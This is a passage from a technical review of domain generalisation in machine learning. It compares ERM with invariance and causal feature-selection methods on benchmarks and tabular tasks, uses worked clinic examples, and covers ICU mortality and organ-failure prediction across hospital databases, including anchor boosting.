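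The 52% on the coloured digits is an average that also hides a failure. When the hidden domain is the one where colour usually disagrees with the label, a network that relies on colour is right only 10% of the time. When either of the other domains is hidden, colour predicts opposite labels in the two training domains, so a network that learns shape instead can reach 75%. These three results would average 53%, close to what both methods scored.

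Leave-one-domain-out has no advantage on the other six datasets. The argument for using it applies to problems where a predictor's relationship to the outcome can weaken or reverse and the analyst has enough domains to see this happen.

### What newer models have changed

Recent methods do beat ERM on some of these datasets. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives these accuracies on PACS, where each column shows the result in one hidden domain:

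| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.2 | 76.0 | 95.9 | 77.1 | 83.8 | 76.0 |
| IRM | 83.0 | 74.5 | 95.8 | 71.1 | 81.1 | 71.1 |
| SAGM | 87.5 | 80.7 | 96.4 | 81.0 | 86.4 | 80.7 |
| GMoE | 89.9 | 83.7 | 98.9 | 76.7 | 87.3 | 76.7 |

GMoE, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network, has the best average, 3.5 points above ERM, but its worst-domain score is only 0.7 points above ERM's. SAGM has a lower average but does 4.7 points better in its worst domain, so the two measures rank GMoE and SAGM differently. IRM scores below ERM in every domain.

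A large pretrained model may already have been trained on data from the test domain. CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, does well on the standard benchmarks without further training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) concludes that these benchmarks are no longer hard enough for such models, possibly because the pretraining data included the test images. Even if it didn't, sketches are not a new domain for a model trained on millions of drawings. A hospital that starts from a pretrained model should check whether the pretraining data included the test hospital's images.

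### Accuracy on the line

The success of ERM fits a wider pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models on data from the training distribution and on data from elsewhere, including altered photographs, satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. Models that were more accurate on data from the training distribution were usually more accurate on the other data too. The two accuracies lay close to a straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

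If this pattern held everywhere, an analyst could choose the model that is most accurate in the training domains and ignore stability. Even then, as Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, the pattern would help to rank models but would not by itself give their accuracy in a new domain without labels.

The clinics show when to expect the pattern. Here are three rules that give increasing weight to the test result, with v = 1 at every clinic:

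| Rule | Error at A | Error at a clinic with c = 1.5 | Error at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 X1 + 0.25 X2 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 3.50 |

The rules rank in the same order at a new clinic with c = 1.5 as at A, but in the reverse order at clinic C. The last rule predicts better than X1 alone wherever c is between about 0.38 and 2.62, even though its relationship to severity is unstable throughout that range.

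Reversals also occur in real data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues studied networks that detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, longer training raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at a new one. The pattern became clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features. It disappeared when they pooled the results from all ten networks and plotted only the models trained for ten passes, which is closer to how earlier studies chose their models. They found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets. In such cases, choosing the model with the highest accuracy in the training domains will miss the models that perform best in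 the new one.

### Do the benchmarks test for spurious correlations?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that ERM does well on most benchmarks because they contain no harmful change in spurious correlations. A benchmark can show the benefit of ignoring a spurious correlation only if using that correlation makes predictions worse in the test domain. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one sufficient condition for this, which is that the correlation reverses in the test domain or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. In the clinic example, clinic C meets this condition, but a target with c = 1.5 does not.

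Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of the condition show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model can score well by detecting tubes. If the test hospital's X-rays also show tubes in most patients with collapsed lungs, the benchmark will favour that model. A useful test would need many patients with collapsed lungs but no tube yet, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

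Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift reveals reliance on spurious features. They audit datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of tasks with naturally occurring shifts, and find that most show accuracy on the line. By their theorem, these datasets are unsuitable for testing whether a method avoids spurious correlations. They recommend using the few datasets that don't show it, and suggest building new ones around natural interventions such as a pandemic.

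The theorem lets a researcher reject a dataset that shows the line, but a dataset without the line may still be unsuitable, because the line is also absent when a shift is so severe that every model fails. The result also depends on which models the researcher compares, as the tissue slides show. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) adds that the kinds of data and shift it studies are not enough to break the line. In its linear analysis, the learned model must also give weight to irrelevant features, in a direction that the shift makes harmful, and classify cases by small margins.

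The choice of benchmark also depends on where the model will be used. If a hospital group wants to know how a model will do at an ordinary new hospital, a sample of ordinary hospitals is the right test, even if no correlation reverses in any of them. ERM's good results on such a sample are evidence in its favour, but they are little guide to how it would do at a hospital like clinic C. A group worried about such hospitals needs the kind of test that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues propose. Their audit therefore weakens the claim that invariance methods have failed at their purpose, but it doesn't show that these methods would have succeeded.

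### Subsets where the relation reverses

A test domain may contain harmful shifts that its average conceals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for them with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains.
2. Record which models classify each test case correctly.
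3. Search for a subset of test cases, of a chosen size, on which the models' accuracy has the most negative correlation with their accuracy in the training domains.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or below were:

| Test data | Cases | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
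| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in the VLCS image collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.85 both over all the images and on random subsets of 50,000, but −0.83 on a subset of 50,000 chosen by OODSelect. Small subsets of the images that models most often misclassified gave a correlation near zero, so OODSelect wasn't simply collecting the hardest cases. The correlation was still negative, though somewhat weaker, when the models used to choose the subset and those used to check it came from different families of network.

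### What a subset chosen afterwards can show

The negative correlation also appears in new models that were not used in the search, so the subset does not merely reflect chance errors by the models that were. The better models do tend to do worse on these particular images. This partly answers the objection that searching for a negative correlation and then reporting one looks circular.

But the search and the check use the same images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into separate groups, but not the test cases, so the result doesn't show that new patients would follow the pattern. Testing that would require a description of the subset that researchers could apply to patients outside the search. The team's descriptions are weak. "Other pleural conditions" were only slightly more common in the selected X-rays (68%) than in the full set (61%). For the photographs, the team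 had language models propose descriptions, but the results were inconsistent.

The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Either a spurious correlation or wrong labels would produce it. If an X-ray's label is wrong, a better model is more likely to disagree with the label and be counted as mistaken. Comparing the subset with the images misclassified most often doesn't rule this out, because models of varying quality may still match a wrong label at different rates. Differences in labelling rules would have a similar effect, and the X-ray collections do follow different annotation guidelines. A model that has learned the training hospitals' rules well will be marked wrong where the new hospital's rules differ. Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain a subset as large as 77%, but a mixture of causes is plausible.

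A strong negative correlation also does not mean a large loss. Suppose that, from the weakest model to the best, accuracy falls from 80% to 79% on 70% of the cases and rises from 50% to 80% on the rest. The correlation on the larger group could be close to −1, yet the best model loses only one point there, and its overall accuracy is 79.3%, compared with 71% for the weakest. A hospital would need to know how large the loss is and which patients it affects before preferring a different model.

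OODSelect therefore supports the claim that an average can hide groups of cases on which better models do worse, but it gives much less support to the claim that spurious correlations are the reason. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recommend using the selected subsets to evaluate new methods. However, the search picks cases on which a particular population of models does badly, so a method may look better there just because it makes different mistakes. The retinal-cell test of DRIG had a similar bias.

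A hospital group can avoid much of this by naming the subgroups, such as patients with collapsed lungs and no chest tube, before it opens the final test data, and then reporting the error for each one at every hospital. If it discovers a troubling subgroup only afterwards, it can write down the definition and test the model on patients admitted later who fit it.

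## Whether to use every variable or only the stable ones

A model that uses every variable can do well at one new hospital and fail at the next, so the case for using it depends on how much new hospitals are likely to differ. In the clinic example, the rule fitted at clinic A, 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2, has the following error at a new clinic with v = 1:

(0.5 − 0.5c)² + (1 − 0.5c)² + 0.25 = 0.5c² − 1.5c + 1.5.

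Predicting from X1 alone has an error of 1 whatever the value of c. The two errors are equal when c² − 3c + 1 = 0, so the rule with the test result is better for c between about 0.38 and 2.62, the range mentioned in the previous section. Since c is 1 at clinic A, the test could respond to severity half or twice as strongly at the new clinic and still be worth using.

Using the test can increase the error much more than it can reduce it, though. The largest reduction is 0.625, at c = 1.5, while the error rises by 2.5 at c = −1 and by 5.5 at c = −2. Suppose c varies between new clinics around a mean of 1, with standard deviation s. The rule's average error is then 0.5 + 0.5s², so the test helps on average as long as s is below 1. If c is normally distributed with s = 0.8, the average error is 0.82, but the test still makes predictions worse at about one clinic in four.

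### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared the two choices on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. All the data are tables of named features, so they could use published research to sort the features of each task into groups:

- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
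- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those that affect the outcome but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- **Anti-causal:** the outcome almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are racial groups. Education, sex, marital status and former smoking count as causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The causal group is often very small:

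| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a range of models, tried 50 settings of each, and chose among them by accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains. They trained 42,000 models for the main results and another 460,000 to check the classification of features.

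In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, within the margin of error. The models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

Nastl and Hardt call the change in accuracy from the original domain to a new one the shift gap. It shows whether stable predictors lose less accuracy, even if they start lower. In seven tasks, the models using every feature lost significantly less than those using causal features. The causal features did better on this measure only for hospital mortality, where the models using them again predicted the majority outcome. The accuracy of such a model changes only with how common that outcome is, so its small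 loss is no evidence of a stable relationship.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Methods designed to find stable relationships did not help either. Eight tasks had the multiple training domains that IRM and REx need, and neither method beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features in any of them. Invariant causal prediction selected variables as causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. The PC algorithm, an older method of causal discovery, did so in four of 14 tasks, but one of the variables it selected as a cause of unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year.

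The one exception was the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where some subsets of the features beat the full set. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the result doesn't support using only causal predictors. Nastl and Hardt don't explain the result. The difficulty of a skill may depend on what each group of students has been taught, in which case the mechanism that produces the outcome would differ between domains.

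### Later evidence

Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight of these datasets. The table gives average accuracy in the new domains, in per cent:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst training domain's error) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
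| REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

These are averages over five random settings of each method, so careful tuning might change them. Every method did worst when restricted to the few certain causes. The last two columns are much closer, and three of the five methods did slightly better without the remaining features. The results therefore show more clearly that a short list of certain causes leaves out too much than that it helps to add features that are clearly not causes.

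Causal knowledge can also help create features, not just select them. *CAFE* (2026) presents a method that uses an approximate causal graph to build new features from existing columns. On census data, the method kept 91% to 95% of its performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method guided by correlations did worse in two of these three shifts than a model using the original columns, which shows that adding more correlated features can do harm. This result doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt, who compared subsets of existing features.

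### Are the shifts too mild?

The causal parents give the lowest worst-case risk over very large shifts, and that protection is wasted if the shifts are small. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out an example with two causes of the outcome and two effects. In the target domain, both causes and one of the effects shift by an amount t. The errors there are:

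- all four variables: 1/3 + t²/9
- both causes and the unshifted effect: 1/2
- the causes alone: 1

When every noise term has a standard deviation of 1, using every variable is best until t reaches about 1.2, and it remains better than using the causes alone until t reaches about 2.4. An analyst who keeps only the causes gives up a stable effect that would halve the error. For linear systems with shifts of this kind, Kostin and colleagues prove that the extra error from using an unstable set of variables grows with the square of the shift, apart from exceptional coincidences.

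An earlier experiment fits this account. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data. Domain generalisation methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was extreme and reversed in the test domain. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the added correlation.

Mild shifts probably explain much of what Nastl and Hardt found, particularly if Salaudeen and colleagues are right that most benchmarks lack harmful shifts. But some of the relationships in these tasks did change, since the anti-causal features alone did extremely badly in two of the new domains. They still helped when combined with the other features.

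### Causes missing from the data

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, argue that the causal features lose because the data omit some of the causes. Other variables then act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about a missing cause. A simplified version of their example shows the effect. Suppose severity depends on admission risk and on frailty, which nobody records, while a walking test W measures frailty imperfectly:

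Y := X1 + F + e

W := F + w

where X1, F, e and w are independent with variance 1. The walking test causes nothing. Predicting from X1 alone has an error of 2, and the best rule with both predictors, X1 + 0.5W, has an error of 1.5.

If a new hospital's patients are frailer by 2 on average, the error rises to 6 with X1 alone but only to 2.5 with the walking test added, because the test picks up part of the difference. If the hospital instead measures walking less precisely, X1 alone predicts better once the extra measurement noise has a variance above 2.

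A search for invariant sets would reject every set of predictors if frailty differed between the training hospitals. Zuo and Wang tested invariant causal prediction on the Washington bicycle data, with each day as a domain, and it selected no predictors. Its squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four weather variables.

This explanation fits the seven tasks in which causal features could only predict the majority outcome, since four or five variables known to be causes cannot include everything that affects a person's income or survival. It also means that keeping a non-causal variable can help for a reason other than luck. If hospitals differ in the missing cause, a non-causal variable that acts as a proxy for it makes predictions more robust.

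### Domains that are reweightings of one another

Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation. Suppose every domain contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome everywhere. The best classifier in one domain is then the best in all of them. A flexible model trained on every feature with plenty of data comes close to that classifier, so leaving features out can only make its predictions worse.

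Taken literally, this is pure covariate shift, in which P(Y given X) stays the same, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it usually changes when accuracy drops sharply between places. But the most accurate classifier depends only on which outcome is more likely for each set of features, so it can stay the same even when the probabilities change a good deal. If the chance that people with certain features have a high income is 90% in one state and 60% in another, the best classification is "high" in both.

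A hospital that sets priorities by predicted risk would care about the difference between a risk of 90% and one of 60%. Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy, with balanced accuracy as a check, so their results are weaker evidence about risk scores than about classification.

### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ERM to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. Their main example is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A medical version might run as follows. Let m be how ill a hospital's patients are on average, which nobody records, and suppose that hospitals with sicker patients give higher doses:

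dose := m + u

recovery := dose − 2m + e

where u and e have variance 1. In every hospital, each extra unit of the drug improves recovery by one point. With three equally large hospitals at m = −3, 0 and 3, however, the pooled regression has a slope of −0.71, because the hospitals that give the most also have the sickest patients. At a fourth hospital with m = 6, this rule has an error of about 6.9. Reddy and colleagues found that IRM, REx and Group DRO also learned the wrong direction in their version.

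Adding each hospital's average dose as a predictor solves the problem. The regression then predicts dose − 2 × (average dose), which has an error of 1 at all four hospitals. The average dose is a proxy for the confounder, and we can calculate it at a new hospital without knowing any outcomes. The correction works because sicker patients raise the dose in the same way everywhere. If the fourth hospital gave high doses for some other reason, it would be wrong.

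Reddy and colleagues also give a general argument for learning relationships specific to each domain. Let Φ be the features a model uses, Ŷ its prediction and D the domain. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They show that

Let Φ be the variables used for prediction, Y the target, D the domain, and Ŷ a prediction computed from Φ alone. The information the prediction carries about the target is then I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y given D) + ½[I(Y; D) − I(Y; D given Φ) + I(Φ; D) − I(Φ; D given Y)] − I(Φ; Y given Ŷ). Adding a variable to Φ never lowers the first term, I(Φ; Y given D), which measures how informative Φ is about Y within domains. But it can raise I(Y; D given Φ), which measures how much the distribution of Y given Φ varies across domains and is zero when that distribution is invariant.

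They then argue that the bracket is zero if a hidden confounder affects both the predictors and the outcome Y, and the predictors are either all causes of Y or all effects of it. Only the first and last terms would remain. Predicting well would then require learning as much as possible about how Φ relates to Y within each domain, and making Φ invariant would bring no separate benefit.

The formula is correct, but the step that removes the bracket does not hold in general. It requires the dose to carry at least as much information about the hospital when recovery is known as when it isn't. If the three hospitals had m = −30, 0 and 30, the dose alone would identify the hospital, but so would recovery, and the dose would add nothing once recovery was known. The bracket would then be positive. The dose example still shows that it can be right to learn relationships specific to each domain, but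 the theorem doesn't establish this for every shifting confounder.

Their evidence that such confounders are common in real data is also weak. They report changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X given Y) and P(Y given X) in all eight datasets, but either a shifting confounder or several separate changes would produce this result. They also estimate I(Y; D given X) at between 1.9 and 2.1 for seven datasets, although it cannot exceed 1 bit for an outcome with two values.

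The case for proxies is better supported. Reddy and colleagues ran simulations in which a hidden variable affected both the predictor and the outcome, and prediction error fell as they added more proxies for the hidden variable. The English-language variable that Liu and colleagues added to the census data, described earlier, also supports using proxies.

### Re-learning unstable variables without labels

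An analyst may be able to learn how an unstable variable behaves in a new domain instead of trusting it as is or discarding it. At clinic C, this can be done for the test using records that contain no severity measurements. Since X2 = c(X1 + e) + n, the slope of X2 on X1 is c, which is −1 there. An analyst who trusts the stable equation for severity can combine this slope with the variance of X2 to derive C's best rule, 0.5 X1 − 0.5 X2, which lowers the error from 1 to 0.5.

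Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, turn this idea into a general method for classification, called stable feature boosting. Suppose half the patients at a new clinic are severely ill, admission risk identifies their condition correctly 75% of the time, and the test is right only 10% of the time. The method works as follows:

1. Use the stable model to give each patient a provisional label, drawn at random with the probability that the model predicts (here 75% or 25%).
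2. Fit a model that predicts these labels from the unstable variable. Among patients with a positive test, 40% have the label "severe".
3. Correct for errors in the labels. If ε₁ is the share of severe cases that the labels get right and ε₀ the share of mild ones, the true probability given the test is (P(label "severe" given test) + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1). The stable model's own probabilities imply that both shares are 62.5%, so the answer is (0.4 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 10%.
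4. Combine the two predictions by multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of severe illness. For a high-risk patient with a positive test, this gives 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, a probability of 25%.

The resulting classifier is right 90% of the time, against 75% for the stable model that supplied the labels. Even a weak stable model is enough in theory, but it requires more unlabelled data because the differences in step 2 are smaller and harder to estimate.

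The proof requires the stable model to be well calibrated at the new clinic and to predict better than chance. It also requires the stable and unstable variables to be independent among cases from the same domain with the same outcome. The three clinics meet this condition because admission risk affects the test only through severity. Suppose instead that a new clinic treats high-risk patients before testing them, so that X2 := Y − 2X1 + n. With v = 1, X1 and X2 then have the same joint distribution as at clinic C, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two clinics. An analyst would derive the same rule as for clinic C, but its error at the new clinic would be 2.5, much worse than ignoring the test.

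In Eastwood and colleagues' experiments, the method raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained with labels from the test domain. On PACS, re-learning the unstable features added two to three points in each style of image. The method also worked on one simulated dataset that violated the independence condition. But on tissue slides from different hospitals, all the methods performed similarly once properly tuned. This result, the closest to medical practice, suggests that the method helps most when an unstable feature is highly informative and easy to separate from the rest.

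Zuo and Wang use unlabelled data differently, to choose which variables to predict from. Their method summarises the predictors in each training domain, for example by their averages and correlations, and learns which sets of variables are useful for which summaries. It then uses the new domain's summary to pick a set. The training data must include domains where a proxy stopped working, or the method can't learn when to drop it.

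This method can also lead to the wrong choice, because unlabelled data don't always show why a variable's distribution has changed. In the walking-test example, suppose W has a variance of 6 at a new hospital instead of 2. Either frailty varies more among its patients or its measurements are noisier, and the unlabelled data look the same in both cases. Using the test gives an error of 2.5 either way, but dropping it gives an error of 6 if frailty varies more and 2 if the measurements are noisier.

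The gains on real data were modest. On the bicycle data, choosing variables day by day reduced the squared error from 35.1 to 33.8, and adjusting every coefficient to the day's weather summary reduced it to 30.4. For income in US states, both methods improved on ordinary regression by less than 1%. When a fixed summary replaced the learned one, adjusting every coefficient gave an error of 24.1 in Alaska, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states.

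### A rule for deciding

Labelled data from the target can be used to refit a model, but even a few labels can help to choose between two finished ones. At clinic C, comparing the errors of A's rule and X1 alone on five labelled patients would identify the better one about 97% of the time. At a clinic with c = 0.5, where the errors are 0.875 and 1, five patients would do so only 59% of the time, but a wrong choice there would add only 0.125 to the error. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed grows in inverse proportion to the difference in error, and that no method can reliably choose with fewer.

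Without labels, the decision depends on how large the shift is likely to be and how much harm a bad failure would do. For gradual shifts, the comparison is between the accuracy a variable adds when nothing changes and the harm from the average squared shift. In the clinic example, if c averages 1 across new clinics, the test is worth using when the average of (c − 1)² is below 1.

For a sudden reversal, let G be the reduction in error when the variable's relationship to the outcome holds, L the increase when it fails, and p the probability of failure at the new site. The variable is worth using if

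(1 − p)G > pL.

If new clinics resemble either A or C, G is 0.5 and L is 2.5, so the test is worth using as long as p is below one in six. But squared error may understate the harm of ranking the sickest patients last, especially if nobody would notice for months. If the harm is ten times L, the limit on p falls to about 2%.

A handful of hospitals cannot show that p is that small. If six hospitals show no reversal, the failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound below one in six would take 17 hospitals without a reversal, and lowering it below 2% would take about 150. Most of the evidence about p therefore has to come from knowing how each variable arises. A laboratory value that every hospital measures the same way can stay in the model even if it is an effect of the outcome. A test or prescription whose meaning depends on local policy should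 stay only if staff would catch a failure quickly and could withdraw the model before it did much damage.

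## A full case: predicting organ failure in intensive care units

Some relationships in intensive care records should be the same in every hospital, while others depend on local policy. Vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, are an example of both. Their effect on blood pressure should be similar in any hospital. But doctors give them to very ill patients, so a prescription also predicts death, and how strongly it does so depends on when a hospital's doctors decide to use the drugs. Several countries have released large databases of these records, so researchers can train a model in some places and test it in others.

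### How far accuracy drops between hospitals

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, measured the drop using eICU, a database from American intensive care units. They had 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals, but tested transfer between hospitals only among the ten largest. They took 1,631 stays from each of the ten and fitted a separate logistic regression for each hospital, predicting death in hospital from age, planned surgery and 12 vital signs and laboratory values. They applied each model at the other nine hospitals, and repeated the procedure with 100 random samples.

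The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The median AUC at a new hospital was 0.801, only 0.018 below its value at the training hospital. But the AUC fell by more than 0.065 in a quarter of the transfers and rose by more than 0.032 in another quarter. For models from the largest hospital, it typically fell by 0.087. At most new hospitals, the predicted risks were also too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

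When Singh and colleagues pooled the hospitals into four regions and moved models between regions, the median drop shrank to 0.001. Pooling may not be the only reason, because the regional models also had 5,000 stays each, three times as many as the single-hospital models. Even then, the share of deaths that the models missed differed between racial groups by a median of four percentage points.

A model trained on many hospitals can perform well on average but much worse at some new hospitals than at others. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, trained one model on half of 46 eICU hospitals and tested it on the rest. The AUC was 0.854 in cross-validation and ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 across the new hospitals. Deaths at each new hospital were between 56% and 143% of the number the model predicted.

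Some of this spread arises because outcomes are harder to predict at some hospitals than at others. These differences can also hide a loss in performance when a model is moved to a new hospital. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues trained a sepsis model on eICU, where its AUC was 0.749. Its AUC rose to 0.769 at a Boston hospital, but that was still 0.055 below the 0.824 achieved there by a model trained in Boston.

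### Earlier tests of invariance methods

Rockenschaub and colleagues used 334,812 stays from eICU and from one hospital each in Amsterdam, Switzerland and Boston. They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. The AUC of a network trained on one database could drop by as much as 0.21 on another. Networks trained on three databases did about as well on the fourth as the best network trained on a single database, though they often overestimated the risks.

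They then compared ERM with REx, Group DRO and three other methods designed to generalise better. CORAL and Fishr match, respectively, the network's internal features and its training gradients across domains, and MLDG rehearses transfer by treating some training domains as if they were new. The table gives the AUC for kidney injury in each held-out database, with the average over all three outcomes in the last column:

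| Method | Amsterdam | Switzerland | eICU | Boston | Average, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.79 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.79 |
| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 | 0.78 |
| MLDG | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.825 | 0.78 |
| REx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.75 |
| Fishr | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.696 | 0.67 |

REx produced the largest gain in the study, 0.071 in Switzerland, but lost between 0.05 and 0.15 in the other three databases. Group DRO was never significantly worse than ERM and was significantly better in two of 12 comparisons at a lenient threshold (p below 0.1).

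The study's design worked against these methods in two ways. Three training databases are very few for learning what varies between hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues also chose the settings by performance on held-out patients from those same databases, which can't show that a predictor is unstable. In the published version, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning* (2024), they conclude that success at a new hospital still depended on training data from compatible hospitals.

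This may explain why studies within eICU have found little room for invariance methods to improve predictions. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* divided eICU by region, and its ordinary models already transferred well. Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Critical Care*, found that giving a model data from the held-out environment did not improve its predictions there. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with more than 200 hospitals in the database, almost every test hospital resembles at least one in the training data.

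### Nine databases and four outcomes

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tried again with more varied data. They also count a 2022 evaluation by Guo and colleagues, of methods for clinical data that shift over time, among the earlier disappointments. Their data cover about 400,000 patients in nine databases, drawn from a collection introduced in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024), which converted the records to a common format.

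| Database | Source | Patients | Cases followed by circulatory failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 207 US hospitals | 188,257 | 17.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston, 2008–2022 | 65,204 | 13.2% |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | 5.2% |
| MIMIC-III (part) | Boston, 2001–2008 | 27,337 | 13.4% |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 21,403 | 3.9% |
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 19,993 | 9.3% |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 22,969 | 15.1% |
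| PICdb | Children's hospital in Zhejiang, China | 12,565 | 1.2% |
| Zigong | Chinese hospital, patients with suspected infection | 2,583 | 4.6% |

Londschien and colleagues used the first six for training and set the last three aside as the most dissimilar. They tested on each of the six after training on the other five, and on each of the last three after training on all six. The two Boston databases come from the same hospital, so when either is the target, the training data include that hospital's records from another period.

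There are four prediction tasks:

- **Circulatory failure within 8 hours.** The patient has high lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, together with low blood pressure or treatment to raise it.
- **Acute kidney injury within 48 hours.** The patient has high creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove), produces very little urine or needs a machine to replace the kidneys.
- **The logarithm of lactate in 4 hours.**
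- **The logarithm of creatinine in 24 hours.**

The models use 100 to 200 predictors, which summarise recent measurements and treatments.

The definitions of circulatory failure and kidney injury include treatment decisions, so the mechanism of Y can vary with hospital policy. The labels also differ between databases. The two Chinese databases rarely record average blood pressure, so Londschien and colleagues counted missing readings there as normal. They did the same for missing urine measurements in all three databases they set aside. The lactate and creatinine tasks avoid this problem because their outcomes are direct measurements.

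### Anchor boosting

Londschien and colleagues apply the penalty from anchor regression, with its strength γ, to boosted decision trees, a popular method for hospital records. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether creatinine exceeds some threshold, and gives each leaf one value. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. With the database as the anchor, anchor boosting works like this:

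1. Start by predicting the average outcome for everyone.
2. For each case, take the current residual and add γ − 1 times the mean residual in that case's database.
3. Fit a tree, at most three questions deep, to these adjusted residuals.
4. Keep the tree's leaves but replace their values. Choose the new values for all the leaves together, so that they minimise the squared error plus the penalty.
5. Add a tenth of this tree to the prediction and return to step 2, until there are 1,000 trees.

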